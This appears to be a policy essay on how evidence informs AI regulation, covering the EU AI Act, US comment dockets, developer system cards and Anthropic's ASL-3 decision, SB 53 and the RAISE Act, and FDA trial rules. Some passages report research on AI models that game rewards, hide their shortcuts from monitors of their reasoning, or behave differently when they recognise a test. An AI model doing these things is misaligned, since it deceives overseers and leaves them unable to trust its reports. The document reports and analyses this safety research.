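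The complaint about sectors is the strongest, though it rests on free-text answers for which the article gives no count. The complaint about the definition is weaker, because most respondents skipped that question, and of those who said yes or no, more than four in five said yes. The wording of the question deserves more criticism than the result, because the Commission asked people to endorse a definition it had already written rather than to offer their own. The matter was still open six years later. In July 2026, the software trade group BSA replied, in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), to the EU AI Office's questions about how to classify high-risk systems.

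The objection to the four levels also conflicts with later work by the same authors. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) report that respondents found a simple division into high and low risk too crude and wanted more gradations, which the four levels provided. The proposal's list of high-risk uses also overlaps a good deal with the uses respondents had named, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure and recruitment.

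The Commission's other evidence, listed in the annexes to its impact assessment, included an outside study of risks to safety and rights, five closed expert seminars, more than fifty conferences and roundtables, a literature review and a catalogue of 132 uses of AI. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not see the study, the seminars or the more than 450 position papers attached to survey replies. Their comparison shows that the Commission departed from some of what it heard in public, but supporting their broader conclusion, that the proposal was only minimally based on evidence, would require examining the rest of the evidence.

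### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

Some of the same doubts arose inside the Commission, whose Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews draft impact assessments before a proposal can go ahead. The Board discussed the AI draft in December 2020 and gave it a negative opinion (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). Board members wanted a firm justification for banning the four practices that the Commission had proposed to prohibit, and a clear basis for the list of high-risk systems. They asked how anyone could reliably identify a high risk in systems that are complex, unpredictable and continually changing. They also told the Commission to make better use of the consultation, including the views of small companies and relevant minorities.

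The Commission submitted a new draft in February 2021. The Board found it much improved and approved it, but still could not tell where the cost estimates came from. It asked the Commission to explain where and why these estimates differed from those in the outside study the Commission had ordered, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

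The draft quantified only the costs. Meeting the requirements would initially cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 per application, with €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying compliance. The Commission listed the main benefit, fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, as "not quantifiable", explaining that nobody could calculate, for example, the economic value of avoiding a violation of rights. It therefore could not use the figures to show that the law was worth its cost, and had to base its case on a description of the problem.

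That description comes from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which lists as evidence the consultations, a European Parliament resolution, Council presidency conclusions, the work of international organisations and "secondary literature". On safety, it describes ways AI can fail, with an example of each. A scanner trained mostly on one group of patients might misdiagnose others, and a robot told to maximise the work rate in a workshop might injure someone in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Unlike the open letters in California, the assessment offers plausible mechanisms for harm, but these do not establish how often the harm occurs.

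### Why threats to rights are hard to measure

In their 2023 article, Grozdanovski and De Cooman attribute the Commission's limited reliance on facts to the AI Act's idea of risk. European rules on chemicals or food deal with physical harm, which scientists can often relate to a dose, but the AI Act deals largely with violations of fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. They cite the legal scholar Claudia Quelle, who pointed out that no one can fix the highest permissible impact on privacy at 2.5 "mg" per person per year. On their account, the EU's values and existing law shaped the Act more than fact-finding did.

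The argument is right that rights have no common unit of harm, but facts still have a lot to contribute. Researchers can measure how often a recruitment program rejects women who are as qualified as the men it accepts. They cannot calculate how much of this is tolerable, but the same is true of harm from a pesticide. In *Pfizer*, the court left the choice of how much risk to tolerate to politicians but still required a scientific assessment.

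Catastrophic harm from a frontier model, the kind of harm at issue in the debate over SB 1047, has no past rate to measure. A survey of interested parties cannot supply one, and the Commission did not try to get one from its survey.

### The later rules on general-purpose models

The evidence in the 2021 assessment covered systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants or controlling a machine. The Commission noted in a footnote that most AI systems still followed rules written by their programmers. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year and a half later, in November 2022. The assessment could not have weighed the rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk, because negotiators created that category only in December 2023.

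EU procedure did not require the Parliament and the Council to fill the gap. Under a 2016 agreement between the institutions, they assess the impact of their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. In December 2022 the member states' governments proposed that the Commission hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment before deciding how the Act's high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Parliament preferred to write duties for foundation models into the Act itself. The final agreement also put the duties in the text, so the extra assessment was dropped.

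The last rounds of negotiation took place behind closed doors, so it is hard to establish what evidence about models the participants saw. The Act's preamble gives some indication of their reasoning. It attributes concern about deliberate misuse, loss of control, and biological and chemical weapons to "international approaches" and cites no test of any model. That basis is closer to the expert warnings behind SB 1047 than to the kind of scientific assessment the court demanded in *Pfizer*.

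The Act also presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject an argument that lacks enough support. This places the burden of proof on the developer, although computing power is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Most of the duties that follow are evidence-seeking rules. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, and the EU's Code of Practice sets out how they can do so. Casper and colleagues would accept thin evidence more readily for duties like these than for a ban. On that view, it is defensible that the EU passed the law before it had the evidence about frontier models, which was to come mostly from the companies.

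### What commenters cite in US proceedings

US agencies also invite written comments on proposed rules and open-ended requests for information, and keep the comments in a public file called a docket. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence in 40 AI-related dockets from ten federal agencies. It included only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

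These dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates, form letters and files without readable text. That left 2,664, about a fifth of the total. The results describe organisations and people who wrote at some length, and leave out most members of the public who commented.

Tran and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each cited source and the sentence citing it. They compared its output with 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Between 80% and 82% of what the model extracted matched their markings, and it found between 81% and 90% of what they had marked. Fixed rules then sorted most sources by type, for example counting a .gov address as a government resource. Claude Opus 5 searched the web to classify 2,714 sources that the rules could not place. The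 researchers kept its 1,355 high-confidence answers, checked 623 of them and found three mistakes. Another Claude-based tool sorted organisations by industry and was right in 84 of 100 test cases. The researchers kept only its more confident answers, but a few organisations are probably still in the wrong group.

Of the 26,540 citations classified, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government resources and 6% to legal sources. Longer comments tend to cite more, so the comparison between groups adjusts for length. A business comment of average length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly ten.

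| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Own work as a share of research cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.6% |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 40.3% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 13.7% |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 15.6% |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6% |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | Not given |

Trade associations and businesses differed so little in citing research articles that the difference could be due to chance. But associations cited legal sources more than three times as much as businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies speak from experience and leave the legal arguments to their associations. The reported docket count for one of the statistical models is only 26, so the comparison by type of source may rest on fewer proceedings than the headline 40.

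Preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the comment was submitted, made up 41.9% of citations to research articles, close to their share in government policy documents. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the newer ones may still. An agency reading these comments would have had to judge many of the papers without the help of peer review.

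### Who cites their own work

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups in how much they promoted their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more than others, as the food industry had in consultations on public health. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. These 38 averaged about 55 each, compared with two or three for everyone else. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

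In the researchers' data, universities cited their own research more often than businesses did, in 462 of 1,146 cases (40.3%) compared with 117 of 748 (15.6%). This contradicts the statement in their discussion that "Business commenters most often refer to their own research." When businesses did cite their own research, 64.1% of it was preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Agencies should perhaps look harder at companies' own research for that reason, but they will not see it especially often.

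Even the university figure needs care, because the researchers counted a self-citation whenever an author of the cited work belonged to the commenter's organisation. A law professor who cites a computer scientist at the same university counts as self-citing, even if the two have never met.

Tran and colleagues borrow two roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate brings evidence that favours one policy, and an honest broker widens the range of options. They see businesses as advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because civil society groups cite more of every kind of source. That inference is doubtful because the study did not examine how commenters used a source or which policy they supported, and a campaign group can cite many papers that all support the same policy.

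Counting citations also misses the evidence that only companies have. A developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model has nothing to cite, so the count would record no evidence. Tran and colleagues think the low figures for business are hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. That criticism is fair where companies make general claims about research, but the figures cannot show that developers know no more than the agencies.

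### Why citations do not measure influence

Research on whether comments influence rules has produced mixed results. Early studies of US rulemaking found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, according to a review by Tran and colleagues. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more effect on final rules. Computer analyses of large collections of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters ask for and what the rules contain. Mass campaigns of identical letters seem to have very little effect.

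An agency may cite a comment without following it. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. This fits the courts' requirement that agencies answer significant comments. A company with good lawyers can therefore expect a careful reply even if its comment doesn't persuade the agency.

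Tran and colleagues counted the sources that commenters cite to agencies, which does not show whether those sources influenced officials. An official might ignore a comment with forty footnotes and act on a two-page letter with one useful dataset. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This suggests that evidence matters, but the respondents were describing their own habits. A stronger test would compare draft rules with final ones and trace each change to the evidence behind it. Tran and colleagues could not do this for AI, because many of the proceedings they studied have yet to produce a rule.

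## Developers' own tests as evidence

A developer's unpublished test may be the best evidence anyone has of what a model can do, even though citation counts don't include it. California and the EU now require documents similar to system cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages. Both largely let companies decide how to draw conclusions about danger from test scores.

### From a test score to a claim about risk

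The argument in a system card usually starts with a threat, such as a person with a science degree trying to make a biological weapon. Staff break the threat into tasks they can test and decide what score would worry them. They then compare the test scores with that threshold, choose safeguards to match, and state how much risk they think remains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows this order for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, moving from threat modelling to an assessment against Google's "critical capability levels" and then to a conclusion. A separate chapter covers whether the safeguards withstand attack. For loss of control, Google also lists the key assumptions behind its assessment.

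A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one, an effort developers call elicitation. They give the model tools, refine their instructions after each failure, and often test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, Anthropic concludes that the model is below the threshold. A high score means only that the test can no longer show the model to be safe, not that the model is dangerous. A rule-in test is meant to show that the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically involve trials with people, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

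### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Anthropic model had. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and until then every model had been at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-4 was for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

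Anthropic concentrated its testing on biological risks. It ran no tests of its own for chemical risks, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration ran the tests for nuclear risks. Anthropic does not publish the results of the nuclear tests.

In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, so Anthropic put the model's uplift, the ratio of the two scores, at 2.53. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70. Every participant made at least one critical error.

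Anthropic's analysis had treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 scored within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The trial's small size supports that caution. Anthropic gave the control group's score a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the true score were 38%, the uplift would be about 1.7, which is acceptable, but if it were 12%, the uplift would be more than 5, which is a significant additional risk.

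The upper threshold, an uplift of 5, was also flawed because this trial could never have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have meant an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it could not have been met either, because the difference could be at most 0.75.

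Other tests for ASL-3 pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
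| Designing viral DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Complete success for at least one pathogen | Not reached |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Reached on three |

One result was above the rule-in threshold, while the score on biological weapons was slightly lower than those of two earlier Claude models. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people graded it by hand, and it learned little from the questions with images because its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many people. The testing team wrote a report, a second internal team criticised it, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decided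 without a formula for combining the evidence.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections that followed. Separate AI models monitored requests and answers and blocked help with biological weapons, and Anthropic paid outsiders who found ways around them. New security controls protected the model's weights from theft. The report also says that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to give its next top model these protections, whether or not it had determined by then that they were necessary. This affects how much the decision to activate them can prove.

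### How "cannot rule out" moves the burden of proof

Under the policy, as Anthropic explained it at the time, stronger safeguards apply when a model reaches a threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anyone at Anthropic who wants lighter safeguards therefore has to show that the model is far enough below the threshold. If the result is unclear, the stronger safeguards apply, so in Underwood's terms, cases too close to call are decided in favor of caution. The developer in the hypothetical trial with eighty volunteers had the same burden when it had to rule out a twenty-point effect.

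A legislator should therefore read the activation of ASL-3 as evidence that the people with the most access to the model could no longer show that the ASL-2 safeguards were enough, not as a finding that the model was dangerous. Anthropic made no such finding and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. Outsiders would have had trouble establishing even the weaker claim about the safeguards.

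The burden was also lighter than it sounds, because "sufficiently far" is a matter of judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64% on the two virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic pointed out that these scores were below the rule-in threshold and released the model under ASL-2. It had other reasons, including the lower uplift in the trial, although the trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable. A stricter judge might have said that Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 for this model either.

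Anthropic could also change the meaning of ASL-3 without a regulator's approval. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been sensible.

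### System cards and risk reports in 2026

Anthropic's original policy also committed the company to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. A safety framework is good evidence of what a company intends now, but much weaker evidence of what it will do in a future emergency, when keeping the promise may be expensive.

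The new policy introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the catastrophic risk from its systems based on their capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026, with one appendix redacted. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules for the redaction and external review of these reports, and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

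By the summer of 2026, Anthropic already treated its strongest models as able to help someone make a known biological weapon, a capability it calls CB-1. The harder question was whether they could help create new ones (CB-2). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

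A month later, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and therefore applied the ASL-3 protections it was already using for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work, and it is reasonable if the earlier model has caused no trouble in use. But any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one, and Anthropic had been less sure about Mythos 5 than about any model before it.

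In September, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again expressed some uncertainty about its judgment of biological risk. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It did so because it had become less certain after companies disclosed recent incidents, not because of a test score. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less favourable estimate, but a regulator cannot tell from the two phrases how much the estimate rose.

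### Choices inside the thresholds

The baseline for marginal risk is one of the most important decisions in a system card, though it looks like a technical detail. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023. If it had used the tools of 2025, including rival chatbots, the added risk would probably have looked smaller. The older baseline is more cautious because a current one would let each company cite the others' models as proof that its own added no risk. SB 53 similarly disregards risks from information only if that information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

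Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, finds another example in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This may make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake, and OpenAI disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the card does not distinguish such value judgments from technical ones. OpenAI also reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become less reliable, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, a decision that is harder to defend as a convention.

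Companies also decide when a test has stopped being useful. Anthropic had a programming task meant to rule out that a model could do two to eight hours of software engineering. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), above the 20% threshold, and Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. This was fair, because easy tests do become uninformative. But a company that retired every test its models passed would never have to act on a threshold, so a reader needs to know which harder test replaced this one.

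### Results that readers do not see

Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results on weapons because publishing them could help attackers, but it gives the complete assessment to its outside testing partners. That is a good reason for secrecy, but a legislator without access still has to take the missing results on trust. Developers also sometimes publish their results too late. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, recount that in 2025 Google did not publish its safety report on the model until weeks after the release, and that a governance expert called the report "meager". Because of the delay, people outside the company could not use the report to judge beforehand whether the release was wise.

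Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a test gives a falsely reassuring result for a dangerous model 30% of the time. A company that runs five independent versions of the test and publishes the most reassuring result will publish a falsely reassuring one 83% of the time. Anthropic guarded against this internally by including in its report to decision-makers the scores that any version of the model achieved during training. The public card mostly has results for the final version.

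A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on that possibility.

### Are admissions of danger more credible?

Courts have long given extra weight to statements that hurt the person making them. American rules of evidence generally exclude second-hand statements, but they sometimes admit one so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. A company that reports a danger in its own product risks losing customers and attracting regulators or lawsuits. The ASL-3 protections also cost money to run and block some legitimate requests. Supporters of SB 53 used this argument. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter in which a coalition led by the nonprofit Secure AI Project wrote that "large AI developers themselves warn that their AI systems could pose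 serious risks".

The usual reply is that developers can benefit from such warnings. Calling a model too dangerous to release without special protections implies that it is powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. Warnings may also lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the bill is a poor example of this strategy. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Chamber of Progress, whose members include several of them, opposed it. The bill could still give a large company that already publishes safety documents a small advantage over a large rival that does not.

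The strength of a company's statement as evidence depends on how much more likely the company would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Establishing the company's motives does not settle that by itself. Suppose a legislator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. If the company would announce a danger nine times in ten when it exists and three times in ten when it does not, the announcement should raise that estimate to about 43%. If the prospect of good publicity would lead the company to announce a danger eight times in ten even when none exists, the estimate should rise only to about 22%.

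Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 is weaker evidence than the trial scores, because Anthropic had planned the protections before it had the results. It also planned the trial, but it could not decide beforehand how well the participants would do. In general, a specific finding reported with its method deserves more weight than a chief executive's warning about future models.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. The admission had very little advertising value. Developers often read a model's reasoning to catch reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. If training punishes the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while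 still taking them.

Google's full report, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, measures the effect of the penalty in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and someone who relied only on the written reasoning would have missed these. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

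Only a developer could have supplied this evidence, because it required records of the model's reasoning throughout training and knowledge of what the training rewarded. An outsider with only the finished model would have seen that it seldom mentioned shortcuts, and would have struggled to tell it from a model that seldom took them. The admission partly served Google's interest, because Google used it to explain why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. It also concerns one small run that Google chose to describe. But the comparison run makes it more persuasive than a bare statement that the problem exists.

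### What California and New York require

GovAI notes that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on companies' existing frameworks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer defines its thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not set a threshold or name a test. The developer must follow its own framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

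A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

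The rules differ for models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the summaries are now confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. State officials will therefore have some information about systems the public has never seen, but outside scientists cannot check it.

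The strongest provision on evidence bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The ban gives system cards a legal weight they lacked when they were voluntary. Late amendments exempted statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. The exemption will usually protect an optimistic judgment that turns out to be wrong. The ban also does not cover a company's failure to run a test, and lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 that might have exposed such failures.

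The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, on which Senator Wiener based SB 53, called transparency about pre-release tests vital but warned that readers might take the results as assurances of safety. The bill does nothing to prevent readers from doing so.

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement relies on published frameworks and reporting. New York adds an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services and sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, $3 million.

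### What the EU can demand

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time a model with systemic risk goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The report describes the model and its behavior, the risks the company identified, its test results and their uncertainties, and its safeguards. It must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some raw material as well as the company's summary. It also includes reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

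The central part is a justification for releasing the model, in which the company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than anything in SB 53. The public sees much less, because the Code calls for publishing only a summary, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

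The Code still lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers must make value judgments, and that developers state what they decided at each one. The Office could then compare how OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals without searching through two differently organised documents, though the disclosures would not show which choice was right.

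The AI Act lets the Commission check what developers submit. Under Article 91, it can demand the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts for these evaluations and demand technical access, including to source code.

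Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It also lets the Commission require a company to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The courts have yet to interpret that phrase, but "substantiated" suggests something like the rule in *Pfizer*, that a regulator needs more than conjecture but less than proof. The burden therefore shifts from the developer, which has to justify its release decision, to the Commission, which must find evidence of a risk in its own evaluation before it can order safeguards against that risk.

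## Studies run by industry in drug, pesticide and chemical regulation

Drug, pesticide and chemical regulators have relied on company-run studies for decades. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US pays for the trials, recruits the doctors who run them and analyses the results before it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pesticide makers also commission the cancer tests on their own products. Regulators attach conditions to this arrangement, several of which they adopted after a scandal or a public dispute.

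### Why companies run the tests

The simplest reason companies run their own studies is money. In 2018 Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated the median cost of a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that decides an approval, at $19 million. A public body that ran such trials would spend heavily on products that failed, while companies kept the profits from the ones that worked. It would also need each company's help, because nobody else makes the product before launch.

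A new drug or pesticide cannot be sold until regulators approve it, so the burden of proof is on the company. Most of the regulators' conditions either limit the company's freedom to design tests that its product will pass or make such tests easier to notice.

### What the FDA checks

Since 1962 US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Courts use the same phrase when they review agency decisions, but the drug law's standard is much stricter. It means evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. FDA regulations list the features of such a trial, including a written plan for the analysis, a valid control group, a way of assigning patients that minimises bias (usually at random), and precautions such as blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug.

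The company and the FDA discuss much of this in advance. Before the first human trial, the company submits its plan and its animal results, and the FDA has 30 days to object. They usually meet again before the pivotal trials. The company can also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which FDA staff review a trial's design before it starts. If they agree to the design, the agency cannot later reject it unless a substantial new scientific issue comes up. The company must also register the trial on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must name the main outcome it will measure, so anyone can see if it later emphasises a different one.

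The application contains data on every patient as well as the company's summary tables. FDA statisticians rerun the analysis and try alternatives, such as leaving out one hospital or changing the assumptions about patients who dropped out. Inspectors compare the submitted data with medical records at some of the trial sites, although in 2007 the health department's inspector general estimated that they visited only about 1% of sites. The FDA reviews applications itself, whereas aviation authorities let manufacturers' staff do part of the approval work. The agency can put difficult questions to an advisory committee of outside experts, who usually meet in public, but it doesn't have to follow their vote.

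In 2025 the FDA began systematically publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug, which gave outsiders a better view of its reviews. Companies had been free to describe these letters in their own words. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases conveyed only about one in seven of the agency's points. But outsiders may be losing another view of the reviews. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said the agency wanted to move away from holding advisory committees on individual drugs.

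### From two pivotal trials to one

The 1962 law refers to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA long took this to mean at least two pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug acts in the body or results from a closely related drug. Many drugs, particularly for cancer, were approved this way. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes a cancer-drug developer who has "never run two trials for approval" since a debate on the subject in the 1990s.

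On 18 February 2026, FDA commissioner Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics center, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one pivotal trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. This had previously been the exception, according to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn. BioPharma Dive reported that they called the old standard "two-trial dogma" and argued that the FDA and companies could now focus on designing one high-quality trial. They also expected a surge in drug development, but the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills pointed out that they cited no evidence for this and said the change might matter less than it seemed.

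The second trial was meant to screen out useless drugs that succeed in one trial by chance. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of succeeding in two independent trials. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 300 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If the FDA required only one successful trial, it would approve 270 working drugs and 17 or 18 useless ones. If it required two, it would approve 243 working drugs and probably no useless ones. The second trial therefore keeps about 17 useless drugs off the market, but also 27 that work. Requiring confirmatory evidence alongside a single trial should screen out some of the 17, but how many depends on how strictly the FDA judges that evidence.

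A very large trial can guard against chance results as well as two smaller ones can, but not against a flaw in the trial itself. Biogen ran two trials of the same design for aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In one, patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo, while in the other they declined slightly faster. In 2020 none of the 11 members of an advisory committee would accept the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. If Biogen had run only that trial, the committee might have had no reason to doubt it. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 despite the committee's vote, because it reduced the protein deposits typical of the disease.

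The way the FDA developed and announced the policy also concerned former senior agency officials, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The policy appeared in an opinion piece (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026), not in a rule on which companies and patients could comment first, so a later commissioner could presumably abandon it just as easily.

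### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud and good laboratory practice

Pesticide companies have less control over the design of their studies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists the tests it requires, from skin irritation to cancer, and publishes guidelines for running them. Under the equivalent international guideline, a rat cancer study has a control group and at least three dose groups, each with at least 50 animals of each sex, and lasts about two years. Most developed countries accept one another's studies if the laboratory followed the guidelines, which saves money and animals.

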